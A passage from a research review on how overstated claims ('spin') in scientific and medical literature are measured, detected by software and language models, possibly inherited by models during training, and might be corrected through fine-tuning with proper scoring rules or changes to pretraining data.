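The older instruments rank causal claims by their wording, from correlation through conditional causation to outright causation. Sumner and colleagues used seven levels for press releases. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, merged them into four, following a scheme from 2017:

| Type of claim | Seven-level code | Four-level code |
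|---|---|---|
| No relationship mentioned | 0 | – |
| "does not cause" | 1 | 0 |
| "is associated with" | 2 | 1 |
| Ambiguous, such as "is linked to" | 3 | 1 |
| "might cause" | 4 | 2 |
| "can cause" | 5 | 2 |
| "causes" | 6 | 3 |

The seven-level scale gives fairly stable results. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) applied it to press releases from 2014 and 2015, with two researchers coding every text. News stories overstated causation 82% of the time when the press release did and 16% of the time when it did not, almost the same as in the original study.

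The scale for advice worked less well. The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news disappeared, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice is the cause. For example, if a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a warning not to overindulge, the scale counts the warning as exaggerated advice.

Even the causal scale makes distinctions that readers may miss. Bratton and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish conditional, ambiguous and associative wording. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that people took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to imply that X causes Y. Moving from "might cause" to "causes" may therefore change a reader's understanding much more than moving from "is associated with" to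 "might cause". The codes rank claims, but the steps between them aren't equal, so their average is hard to interpret.

Wright and Augenstein used the scale to test whether software could detect exaggeration. They assembled 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts that experts had already coded. The press release made the stronger claim in 144 pairs and the weaker one in 113, and the two matched in 406.

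Their best system reached a macro-F1 of 0.61. F1 combines the share of a system's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the three outcomes. A program that always answered "same" would be right 61% of the time but score a macro-F1 of 0.25. The system had the most trouble when one text made a direct causal claim and the other made a conditional one. This is a serious weakness for measuring spin, because changing "may reduce" to "reduces" is one of the simplest ways to overstate a finding.

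Because these labels compare press releases only with abstracts, they don't measure warranted strength. As a simple rule for judging that, Adams and colleagues suggest that most correlational evidence warrants "may cause" and most experimental evidence warrants "can cause" or a direct statement, unless the weight of evidence is unusual. But a study's results matter as well as its design. The breast cancer trial was a randomised experiment, but with a P value of .43 it did not warrant "treatment A delays progression".

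### Automatic detection of overstatement

Newer tools compare a claim with the evidence for it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a claim from the abstract or introduction of a machine-learning paper and searches the rest of the paper for supporting passages, tables and figures. It then scores the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The researchers developed it on 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. Eight language models selected the evidence and scored the claims, both with and without the papers' peer reviews.

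In one demonstration, the researchers reworded a claim about how a model's internal representations move during training, without changing the evidence. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The stronger wording correctly scored higher, but this is a single example, and a claim to have a proof that doesn't exist is easier to detect than an unjustified "clearly".

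James and colleagues measured accuracy with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when scores are in the wrong order or consistently too high or low. The best model without fine-tuning reached 0.49, and the best fine-tuned model reached 0.58. But the reference scores were averages from the eight language models, so these figures measure how well one model predicts other models' scores.

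The human check covered only 30 claims, scored by two raters with PhD-level expertise. Agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If this statistic behaves roughly like a correlation, 30 claims leave a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.8. The search for evidence can also miss a lot. The best search tool's top 20 results contained only 48% of the supporting items, although an average claim had about 23 of them. A scorer that misses evidence may rate a sound claim as overstated.

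Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, test whether an abstract's conclusion makes clear if the trial met its primary outcome, so they don't need to define spin. They had three OpenAI models classify 250 cancer trials as positive or negative, once from the conclusion alone and once from the title and full abstract. If a model classified a failed trial as positive from the conclusion but negative from the title and full abstract, the conclusion might contain spin.

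The best model, o1, had an F1 of 0.93 with the conclusion and 0.97 with the full abstract. It changed its answer in this way for 10 of the 104 failed trials. Six of the 10 conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, one stressed a subgroup that did better, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which. The other two were false alarms. Their conclusions stated clearly which treatment had done better, but o1 failed to identify that treatment as the control.

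An advantage of this method is that people rarely disagree about the correct answer. Two annotators classified 97.2% of the trials the same way, whereas coders looking for spin often agree only moderately.

However, the method probably misses a lot of spin. It flagged about 10% of the failed trials, while Boutron, Dutton and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts they studied for such trials. The difference may partly reflect the different samples, but a conclusion can also admit that a trial failed and still call the treatment promising. The model would then classify the trial correctly, and the method would not detect the spin. The method could also miss spin when the model remembers a trial's result, because the conclusion may not mislead it.

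Other tools detect one component of spin. Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether small models can tell if the outcome a trial reported matches the one it planned. "Glycaemic control" counts as a match for a standard blood sugar measure, for example, but "systolic BP" doesn't match "blood pressure" because it is only part of that measure. Three models voting together were right 90% of the time, compared with about 79% for always answering "different". Their F1 was 0.78, while older models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task reached 0.87 to 0.90 on a version of the data that still contained duplicates. About a tenth of the language models' explanations contained hallucinations, so their answers need checking even when the explanation seems plausible.

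Perlis used GPT-4 Turbo, validated on abstracts with known labels, to estimate that 44.6% of 663 abstracts from three psychiatry journals had possible or probable spin. A less accurate detector could badly understate the difference between two models, even if it errs equally often on spun and neutral text. Suppose it is right 67% of the time, the average accuracy that Yun and colleagues found, on both kinds of text. If one model spins 50% of its answers and another spins 20%, the detector will flag about 50% and 40%, so a difference of 30 percentage points will look like 10.

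### Whether wording reflects confidence

A claim-strength score measures how strongly an answer is worded, which may be a poor guide to what the model has learned about the finding. If a model used "perhaps" only when its confidence was low, researchers could infer its confidence from its hedges, even if people used the word differently.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and measured how often the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedge.

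The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions. When the researchers used them to predict confidence on another set, the typical error rose from 0.08–0.16 to 0.12–0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The values for different hedges were also close together.

Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one set to another, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges is therefore a much better guide to its confidence than whether it chooses "perhaps" or "probably". These confidence estimates depend partly on another language model, which judged whether answers contradicted each other.

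Training on scientific text might also affect a model's wording and its internal confidence differently. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models fine-tuned on scientific material with the general-purpose models they were built on. Each model wrote paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts without a source. A program scored the certainty of the wording from 1 to 6, and the researchers measured internal confidence by the probabilities each model gave its own words.

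They conclude that the scientific models were more assertive but less confident. The median certainty score was 4.87 for the scientific models and 4.84 for the general ones, a tiny difference. The typical probability per token was about 0.86 for the scientific models and 0.88 for the general ones. The pattern was also inconsistent, since average certainty was higher in five of the seven scientific models and average internal confidence was lower in four, but only three showed both.

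Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully established whether these measures capture overclaiming. A low probability may mean only that a model could have phrased the same fact in many ways. Still, scoring only wording could miss a change in belief, and measuring only probabilities could miss a change in style.

### When the judge shares the bias

An experiment on inherited spin would produce thousands of answers, so researchers would probably use a language model to score most of them. This is circular if the model acting as judge has itself learned from spun abstracts. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, human experts rate the strength of an answer's claim about a drug at 7 and the strength warranted by the evidence at 4. The excess is 3 points. A judge that has learned the literature's optimism might also rate the claim at 7 but rate the warranted strength at 6, and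 so find an excess of only 1 point.

If the judge makes the same error for both models, the error cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. But a judge may miss differences that people would notice. If the judge has also inherited spin and rates "showed a trend toward improvement" as a neutral description of a nonsignificant result, it may give the same score to a model that learned the phrase and one that did not. The experiment would then find no inherited spin even though the first model had it.

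Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily solve this. James and colleagues removed each of their eight models in turn and found that the average scores barely changed, so no single model dominated the results. But all eight could still share a bias. Giving the models human peer reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. This could mean that the models already agreed with the reviewers, or that the reviews rarely discussed the wording of particular claims.

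Human raters therefore need to score at least a random sample of answers, without knowing which model wrote each one. A separate group should judge how strong a claim the evidence warrants. This group should see the trial's registered plan and full results but not the authors' conclusion, since spin can sway experts too. Researchers could then check whether the automatic judge finds the same difference between the two models as the human raters do. A high overall correlation isn't enough, because a judge can rank easy cases correctly and still miss the subtle difference the experiment is meant to measure.

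Human judgments can also be unreliable. In the study by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, pairs of annotators judged whether scientific claims were factual, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.30 overall, ranging from 0.57 in the life sciences to 0.06 in the arts and humanities. Medicine is a sensible field to start with because researchers can check claims about trials against their registered outcomes.

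### A formula for inherited spin

Let S be the claim strength of an answer and W the warranted strength, both on the same scale from 0 to 10. The excess assertion is

E = S − W.

Inherited spin is then

mean E of the model trained on the spun corpus − mean E of the model trained on the neutral corpus.

The two models' training corpora must contain the same studies, results and amount of text, and differ only in how strongly the texts state the findings. All later training must also be the same. Publication bias then affects both models equally, so it doesn't contribute to the difference between them.

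Suppose the evidence warrants an average strength of 4.5. The model trained on spun text averages 6.0 and the one trained on neutral text averages 5.5, so their excess assertion is 1.5 and 1.0 points. The difference of 0.5 points is inherited spin, which is a third of the first model's excess. The other 1.0 point has other causes, such as post-training or a request for a short answer.

If both models make claims about the same finding, W is the same for both and cancels. Inherited spin is then the difference in average claim strength, 6.0 − 5.5 = 0.5, and errors in judging W don't affect it. Interpreting the result still requires W. If the averages were 4.5 and 4.0, the difference would still be 0.5, but the model trained on spun text would be stating findings correctly and the other would be understating them.

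An answer can also overstate a lack of benefit, so raters should score separately how strongly it claims a benefit and how strongly it denies one. Otherwise, a model that had come to deny benefits regardless of the evidence could appear to have inherited spin.

During later training, two models can learn from identical example answers, but any reinforcement learning will use each model's own outputs, which will differ. Researchers can keep the procedure, questions and reward rules the same, and count any resulting differences as effects of the original text. They should also test both models before post-training to find out whether post-training reduces or enlarges the difference between them.

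### A proposed experiment

The following design combines the formula with the earlier experiments on implanted facts. Researchers would take several hundred real trial results and replace the drugs' names with invented ones, so that a model could not learn the answer from other text in the corpus. For each trial, they would prepare a spun and a neutral set of abstracts, press releases and news stories. Both sets would have the same figures, length and number of documents.

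The same language model should write both versions, because otherwise the models in the experiment might respond to the writer's style instead of the spin. Human editors should check that the neutral version does not understate the result or hedge every sentence. If it did either, the experiment would partly measure the effect of excessive caution.

The researchers would then train two models from scratch. For half the claims, chosen at random, model A would receive the spun version and model B the neutral one. For the other half, they would swap the versions. Suppose model A were 0.3 points more assertive than model B for reasons unrelated to spin. This would add 0.3 to the difference between spun and neutral versions for half the claims and subtract 0.3 for the other half, so the effects would cancel out.

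Swapping can detect inflated beliefs about particular drugs but not a general habit of overstatement. Both models would learn from an equal mixture of spun and neutral text, so if spin made them more assertive about science in general, that effect would cancel out too. To detect the habit, researchers would need to train another pair of models, one entirely on the spun versions and one entirely on the neutral ones, and test both on trials that appeared in neither corpus. This second comparison is closer to the full definition of inherited spin.

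Researchers should randomly assign each claim a number of documents, for example 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Slocum and colleagues found a threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents in fine-tuning, but it could be quite different in pretraining. Researchers could also add a fixed number of critical reviews for some claims to test whether the reviews offset the spin.

To test wording, researchers would ask each model to describe a trial's result in a short answer to a patient or a colleague. Asking a model to continue an abstract would be less useful, because one trained on spun abstracts should continue them with spin. Researchers could also give the figures from a new trial to the two models trained entirely on spun or neutral text and ask each for a conclusion.

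To test what a model believes, researchers would ask it for numbers, such as the drug's hazard ratio or the probability that a larger trial would find a benefit, without showing it a source. They should word each question in several ways. If the true ratio in the trial was 0.92, and the model gave 0.85 after training on spun text but 0.92 after training on neutral text, it would have learned an inflated belief from the spun text, even if both answers contained "may". If the estimates matched but the model wrote more assertively after training on spun text, it would have learned only a writing style.

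### The number of claims and training runs

For each claim, researchers would subtract the score of the model that saw the neutral version from the score of the model that saw the spun one. The number of claims they need depends on the size of the average difference they want to detect and on how much the differences vary. Suppose they want to detect 0.5 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the usual formula gives

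n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 126 claims.

Here 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The standard deviation of 2 is an assumption that a pilot study would need to check. If it were 3, the experiment would need about 283 claims. If the judge detected only half of the true difference, the effect to detect would be 0.25 points, and the experiment would need about 500 claims even if the standard deviation stayed at 2.

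The figure of 126 claims also covers only one dose. To estimate the effect at each of four doses with the same precision, researchers would need 504 claims. Each corpus would then contain about 1.4 million documents on these trials. At 500 tokens per document, that is 700 million tokens, or 0.7% of a corpus of 100 billion.

Testing models on more claims can't make up for training too few models. Two models trained on the same text will differ somewhat if they start from different random weights or see the documents in a different order. Suppose this makes a model's average claim strength vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With one model per corpus, the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42 regardless of the number of claims, which is almost as large as the effect of interest. With five models per corpus, the standard deviation of the difference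 between the two corpus averages falls to about 0.19.

A model's overall tendency to be assertive mainly affects the comparison between entirely spun and entirely neutral corpora, because swapping the spun and neutral versions cancels it in the other comparison. Even with swapping, a training run might affect related claims together, for instance by making a model more positive about all heart drugs. Researchers should therefore repeat the swapped comparison in new runs too.

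Cost limits the size of the models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁰ operations. One data-centre chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could do this in about 420 hours. At an assumed $3 per hour, each run would cost about $1,250, and many university groups could afford ten runs. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 7,000 times as much computing and cost nearly $9 million per run. These figures leave out the cost of writing the documents, post-training and human raters.

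It is therefore realistic to start with small models, though the results may not hold for large ones. A model with 1 billion weights might copy stock phrases without learning a usable estimate of a drug's effect. Training several sizes would show whether inherited spin grows or shrinks as models improve.

### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers could save most of the cost by continuing the pretraining of two copies of an existing base model, one on each set of documents, and then giving both copies the same post-training. The OLMo models would suit this well because their training data is public. However, all the test documents would come at the end of pretraining, which might give them more influence than if they were scattered through an ordinary corpus. The base model would also have already learned from real spun abstracts, so even the neutral copy would have some exposure to spin, and the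 experiment would measure the effect of adding more.

Fine-tuning a finished assistant is even cheaper and would work for testing the questions, judges and doses, but it can't show how much inherited spin remains after post-training.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared existing scientific models with their general-purpose versions, which requires no new training. But those pairs differ in the subjects, quality and format of their additional training text, and their developers used different methods. None of the pairs includes a model trained on the same papers in neutral language. Even a large and consistent difference in assertiveness could therefore come from learning more science, the fine-tuning procedure or the ordinary style of scientific papers rather than from spin.

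## Whether fine-tuning can reverse inherited spin

If a model has inherited spin from pretraining, the cheapest remedy would be fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to fine-tune a model specifically to reduce spin. But researchers have trained models to hedge more accurately, to give better probabilities for scientific hypotheses, and to learn from failed experiments, and their results suggest which parts of the problem would be easy to fix.

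Suppose a model has learned from spun text that a drug's hazard ratio is 0.85, when the trial found 0.92. Fine-tuning might change only the wording, so that the model writes "may delay progression" instead of "delays progression". It might change the probability the model gives when asked whether a larger trial would find a benefit. Or it might change the underlying estimate, so that the model puts the ratio near 0.92 however the question is worded, and uses that figure when comparing treatments or planning a trial.

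### Hedging in proportion to confidence

Post-training can remove hedges, but it can also teach a model to use them well. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had models answer each of about 5,650 trivia questions ten times. They added a hedge to each answer based on how many of the others did not contradict it. They described an answer as "possible" if it was consistent with about half of the others, and "certain" if it was consistent with more than 90%. They then fine-tuned each model on its own hedged answers.

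Fine-tuning raised OLMo 2 (13 billion weights) from 0.52 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 means hedges match confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Asking the model to express uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58. The fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on one chip and lowered answer accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

This method needs no answer key, because it bases hedges on how consistent the model's own answers are. For the same reason, it can't correct an inflated belief. If 19 of 20 sampled answers say that a useless drug works, the method teaches the model to call this "certain", even if it used to write "may". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a misinformed model can still mislead people after this training.

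*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to pursue the same goal. The model gives a numerical confidence for each sentence and gets a higher reward when the number matches the consistency of its sampled answers. Training gives extra weight to those of its better answers where the model also predicted how good the match would be. Another model then turns the numbers into hedges. The reward also covers accuracy, so this method does use correct answers, but its main purpose is still to make the model report its confidence faithfully.

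It is not obvious how either method would transfer from trivia to medicine. The gains in the first study carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, but Liu and Cohan found that the same hedge reflects different levels of confidence in different kinds of task.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

To train a model to state accurate probabilities, developers need a reward that the model can't increase by exaggerating. Let θ be 1 if a hypothesis turns out to be true and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that the model states. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used the reward

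r = 1 − (p − θ)².

If the true probability is q, the model earns 1 − (1 − p)² with probability q and 1 − p² with probability 1 − q. The average works out to

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The model controls only the last term, which is zero when p = q and lowers the reward otherwise. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The Brier score is the average of (p − θ)² over many forecasts, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

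Some rewards that look just as reasonable encourage exaggeration. Suppose the reward were 1 − |p − θ|, where p is the reported probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A model that assigned the hypothesis a 70% probability would expect an average reward of 0.58 for reporting 70% but 0.70 for reporting 100%.

A proper scoring rule doesn't protect against spin by itself. The pretraining loss is also strictly proper, and it trains a model to match its corpus, including the spin. Fine-tuning can do better only if the values of θ it uses are closer to the truth than the literature is.

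### A test on 96,000 hypotheses

Igoe and colleagues built a training set of 96,000 biological hypotheses, divided equally among three fields. In the first, each hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells; in the second, that certain cancer cells need a gene to grow; and in the third, that a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction. For each hypothesis, the model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and outputs a probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. They used another 6,000 hypotheses for testing.

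The researchers compared two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, with Qwen3, a downloadable model with 30 billion weights. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0. The first states a probability immediately, and the second reasons before stating one. They trained both with the reward above. The third is a classifier that outputs a number instead of text, and they trained it with a different proper scoring rule.

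In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a model gives a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one. "Calibration error" is the typical gap between the probability a model gives and how often hypotheses given that probability were supported.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
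| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.171 |

Both leading models ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than they would have been if the models had always answered 50%. Claude Opus 5 beat that baseline only on genetic variants.

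The last column shows that most of this failure came from using the wrong part of the probability scale. For each model and field, the researchers fitted a two-parameter curve to correct the model's stated probabilities, then tested it on held-out hypotheses. This brought Claude Opus 5 to 0.200, close to the trained models. But fitting the curve requires knowing which hypotheses in the field were supported, so it needs correct labels, as training does.

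About half of the test hypotheses on genetic variants also appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing all such overlaps from the three fields changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorisation explains little of the improvement.

### What carried over to a new field

Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. The table shows how much of the improvement from full training remained, where 0% is the untrained Qwen3 and 100% is the classifier trained on all three fields. "Separation" is how well the forecasts sort hypotheses into groups with higher and lower rates of support.

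| Field left out of training | Improvement in calibration kept | Improvement in separation kept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

The model kept most of its improvement in calibration but became barely better at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones in the new field. In two of the three fields, it still did worse than assigning every hypothesis a 50% probability would have.

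Even the better calibration may not be a general skill. The researchers balanced every field so that half of its hypotheses were supported, and they acknowledge that this may explain why the calibration transferred to other fields. A model that has learned that about half of all hypotheses succeed will seem well calibrated in another balanced field, but not in one where only a tenth succeed.

### Whether the model uses its new probabilities

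Training also changed how the models responded to evidence. When Qwen3 answered immediately, it adjusted its probabilities after a new result by about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. After training, its adjustments were close to the right size. The classifier had the best Brier score but still overreacted. Igoe and colleagues point out that some of the apparent overreaction in the models that answer in text is random variation between answers, though this doesn't affect the classifier. A model that overreacts less to ordinary results might also be harder to sway with a spun abstract, but the researchers did not test this.

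In another task, models had to choose which experiment to look at next. When asked directly, the trained model chose no better than the others. Its training helped only when a separate algorithm used the classifier's probabilities to calculate how informative each experiment was likely to be. The first experiment chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best leading model.

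A model can therefore learn to state good probabilities without making better decisions on a closely related task. After similar training on clinical trials, a model might give a realistic estimate when asked for a number but still recommend the same drugs as before.

### Underconfidence and inherited optimism

Igoe and colleagues describe the untrained models as underconfident, meaning that hypotheses were supported more often than the models predicted. If the models had simply learned from the literature that hypotheses usually succeed, their probabilities should have been too high. That simple account of inherited optimism is therefore wrong, at least for these models on these questions.

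But the result may reflect the test more than the models. In the original data, only about 9% of the measurements of drug effects were significant, and cancer cells needed the gene in about 10% of the combinations. The researchers raised both shares to 50% for the test. Suppose a model is given evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. It should answer 80% if half of such hypotheses are true, but only 31% if a tenth of them are. A model whose answers accounted for how rare these effects are would therefore look underconfident on the balanced test.

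The pattern across fields fits this explanation. The data on genetic variants come from a catalogue of published associations, nearly all of them significant. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.08 on these data, compared with 0.33 and 0.31 in the other two fields. GPT-5.6-Sol was also best calibrated on genetic variants. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, though, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse.

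The format also leaves little room for spin to have an effect. The evidence is fold changes, P values and similar figures, without any author's conclusion, and none of the hypotheses is that a treatment helps patients. A model that is too pessimistic about whether a drug switches on a particular gene could still be too optimistic about whether a new cancer drug extends life.

### Where correct labels come from

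The main obstacle to training against spin is finding labels without it. Chauhan's gap for psychology combines earlier research showing that papers present about 92% of their hypotheses as successful with the 2015 project's finding that 36% of findings replicated. Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly 36% of the hypotheses are true and that a developer labels each hypothesis as its paper presents it. The table shows the expected Brier scores of three constant forecasts.

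| Forecast | Score against the papers' labels | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Training would reward the forecast of 0.92, even though it scores by far the worst against the truth, and would pull a model that began at 0.36 towards it. The developer would see the Brier score improve throughout. More labels from the same journals wouldn't help, because nearly all the labels' errors go in the same direction.

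Igoe and colleagues avoided most of this problem because two of their fields have large screens that record every measurement, whatever the result. Few other areas of science have anything similar. The study's labels are also imperfect. "Supported" means that one measurement passed a set threshold, so a real but small effect can be labeled unsupported.

For medicine, trial registries are the most promising source. A developer could ask the model for the probability that a trial will meet its primary outcome and take θ from the registered result. But if sponsors post successes more often than failures, the bias returns. Suppose 50 of 100 trials succeed, and sponsors post results for 45 of the successes and 30 of the failures. The success rate in the labels is then 60% instead of 50%.

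Replications provide labels in other fields, but there are few of them. The largest recent programme covered 164 papers, enough to estimate an overall replication rate of around 50% to within about 8 percentage points. That could correct a model's average level of optimism, but 164 papers are far too few to teach it which findings to believe. The transfer test suggests that the model would need to learn this separately for each field.

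Labels for wording are also scarce. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes an exaggeration detector whose training data included 4,500 findings labelled for claim strength but only 200 pairs labelled for exaggeration. Neither kind of label shows how strong a claim the evidence supports.

The spun and neutral abstracts that Yun and colleagues used have limits as training examples. There are only 30 original pairs, and every trial in them missed its primary outcomes, so a model could do well on all of them by learning to say that treatments don't work. Some of the neutral versions also overstate the absence of a benefit, and the model would learn that error too. A better training set would include successful and inconclusive trials, with conclusions written by people who had seen the full results.

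### Failed experiments as training data

Lee argues that adding failures to the training data would correct the bias at its source, and cites *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) as early support. Toniato and colleagues started with a model trained on about 396,000 successful reactions from US patents, which predicts a reaction's product from its starting chemicals.

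Two methods improved the model. Ordinary fine-tuning used only successful reactions. The other method also used 748 failed reactions to train a small classifier to tell successes from failures, then rewarded the model for predictions that the classifier scored as likely to succeed.

| Successful reactions available | Accuracy, fine-tuning on successes | Accuracy, rewards that also use failures |
|---|---|---|
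| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With only 22 successes, ordinary fine-tuning brought no improvement, but using the failures helped. With 220 successes, fine-tuning on the successes was clearly better. The reward method was also unstable, and with 22 successes it did poorly on one of five random splits of the data.

The researchers generated the failures in this dataset by moving one atom to the wrong position in the product, rather than collecting unpublished experiments from chemists. They also tested the method on real laboratory data, where they counted a yield of 1% or less as a failure. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4% when few successes were available, and from 87.7% to 89.1% when all of them were. So real failures can help too, though the gains were small.

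The study supports the view that models can learn something from failures that a small set of successes doesn't teach them. It doesn't show that learning from failures corrects optimism, because the model writes chemical formulas rather than claims, and the researchers measured whether it predicted the right product, not whether it expected too many reactions to succeed.

*Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* notes that chemists seldom publish negative outcomes, which biases models towards predicting that a reaction will work. The variety of the data matters too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a dataset in which almost 45,000 of 75,600 reactions of one type used the same reagent. Reproducing that concentration in the training data raised prediction error by about 30%, while a few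 thousand varied examples reduced the error substantially.

Failures also need interpretation before they can serve as labels. Lee separates sound experiments that found no effect from experiments that failed because of poor methods, and adds a category for cases where nobody can tell which. A failed trial with too few patients is weak evidence against a drug, so a model that learned to treat every such trial as a refutation would become too pessimistic.

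### How a correction could fail

A model can most easily reduce its overclaiming by hedging everything. If a human or automated judge rewards caution, the model may learn to write that vaccines "may" prevent measles. A proper scoring rule discourages this, because a forecaster who correctly gives 95% to one hypothesis and 5% to another scores better than one who gives both 50%. Rewarding calibration alone is not enough, because if 36% of hypotheses are true, a model that answers 36% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish a good drug from a useless one. Any test of a correction should therefore include well-supported findings and check that the model still states them firmly.

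A correction can also change how confident an answer sounds without fixing its errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite an answer to match a target level of confidence, with instructions to keep the meaning and adjust only the tone. This is useful when the answer is sound. But if the answer contains the false claim that a drug halves the risk of a stroke, the rewrite might change "halves" to "might halve", and the number would still be wrong.

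Even if fine-tuning really changes a model's beliefs, later training for another purpose may partly undo the change, and fine-tuning on short questions may not affect the model's long reports. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents before a model began to adopt an implanted belief, so a few hundred corrections may be too few to displace a message repeated across decades of papers. To detect these failures, researchers would need to repeat their tests after further training, and on tasks very different from the corrective examples.

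Fine-tuning on more scientific material, without correct labels, is not a promising substitute. The scientific models that Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested scored slightly lower on factual accuracy than the general models they were built on. When a program checked the models' claims against survey papers, the median score was 0.632 for the scientific models and 0.667 for the general ones. When it used web pages instead, the medians were 0.600 and 0.647. The decline may not be real, because these checks agreed only weakly with human judgments and the scientific models came from developers who used different methods, but the scores show no sign of improvement. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that fine-tuning overwrote some of the models' existing knowledge.

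### Changing the pretraining data instead

Developers could also try to keep a model from learning spin by filtering its pretraining data, labelling the sources or adding null results. No experiment seems to have compared these options for spin, but simple examples show some of their strengths and weaknesses.

Filtering out spin depends on a good detector. Suppose 58 of 100 abstracts of nonsignificant trials contain spin. Suppose also that a detector is right 67% of the time, the average accuracy in the experiment by Yun and colleagues, on both spun and neutral abstracts. Deleting every abstract it flags would remove 53, and about 40% of the remaining 47 would still contain spin.

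Even a perfect filter for spun abstracts would remove evidence of failure, because spin seems to be most common in reports of disappointing trials. If 60 of 100 published trials succeeded and 23 of the 40 unsuccessful ones have spun abstracts, deleting those 23 raises the apparent success rate from 60% to 78% (60 of 77). Rewriting the spun abstracts, or adding the registered result beside each one, would be better.

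Developers could keep all the text and label each document by source, for example as a press release, a journal abstract or a registry record. The labels could help a model learn how the sources differ, and developers could then train it to follow the more reliable ones. But a label does not show which source is right. The model can learn that only if the data also include the later evidence, in a form it can connect to the original claim.

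Adding unpublished null results to the training data would address publication bias, which neither filtering nor labels can fix. In the earlier example of 100 trials, journals published all 40 successes but only 20 of the 60 failures. Adding registry records for the other 40 failures would restore the true success rate of 40% if the model learned equally from every trial. But a successful trial may also have a press release and several news stories. If each success appeared in five documents and each failure in one, 77% of the documents would still describe successes. Developers would have to repeat the null results or write them up in several forms to offset the extra coverage of successes.

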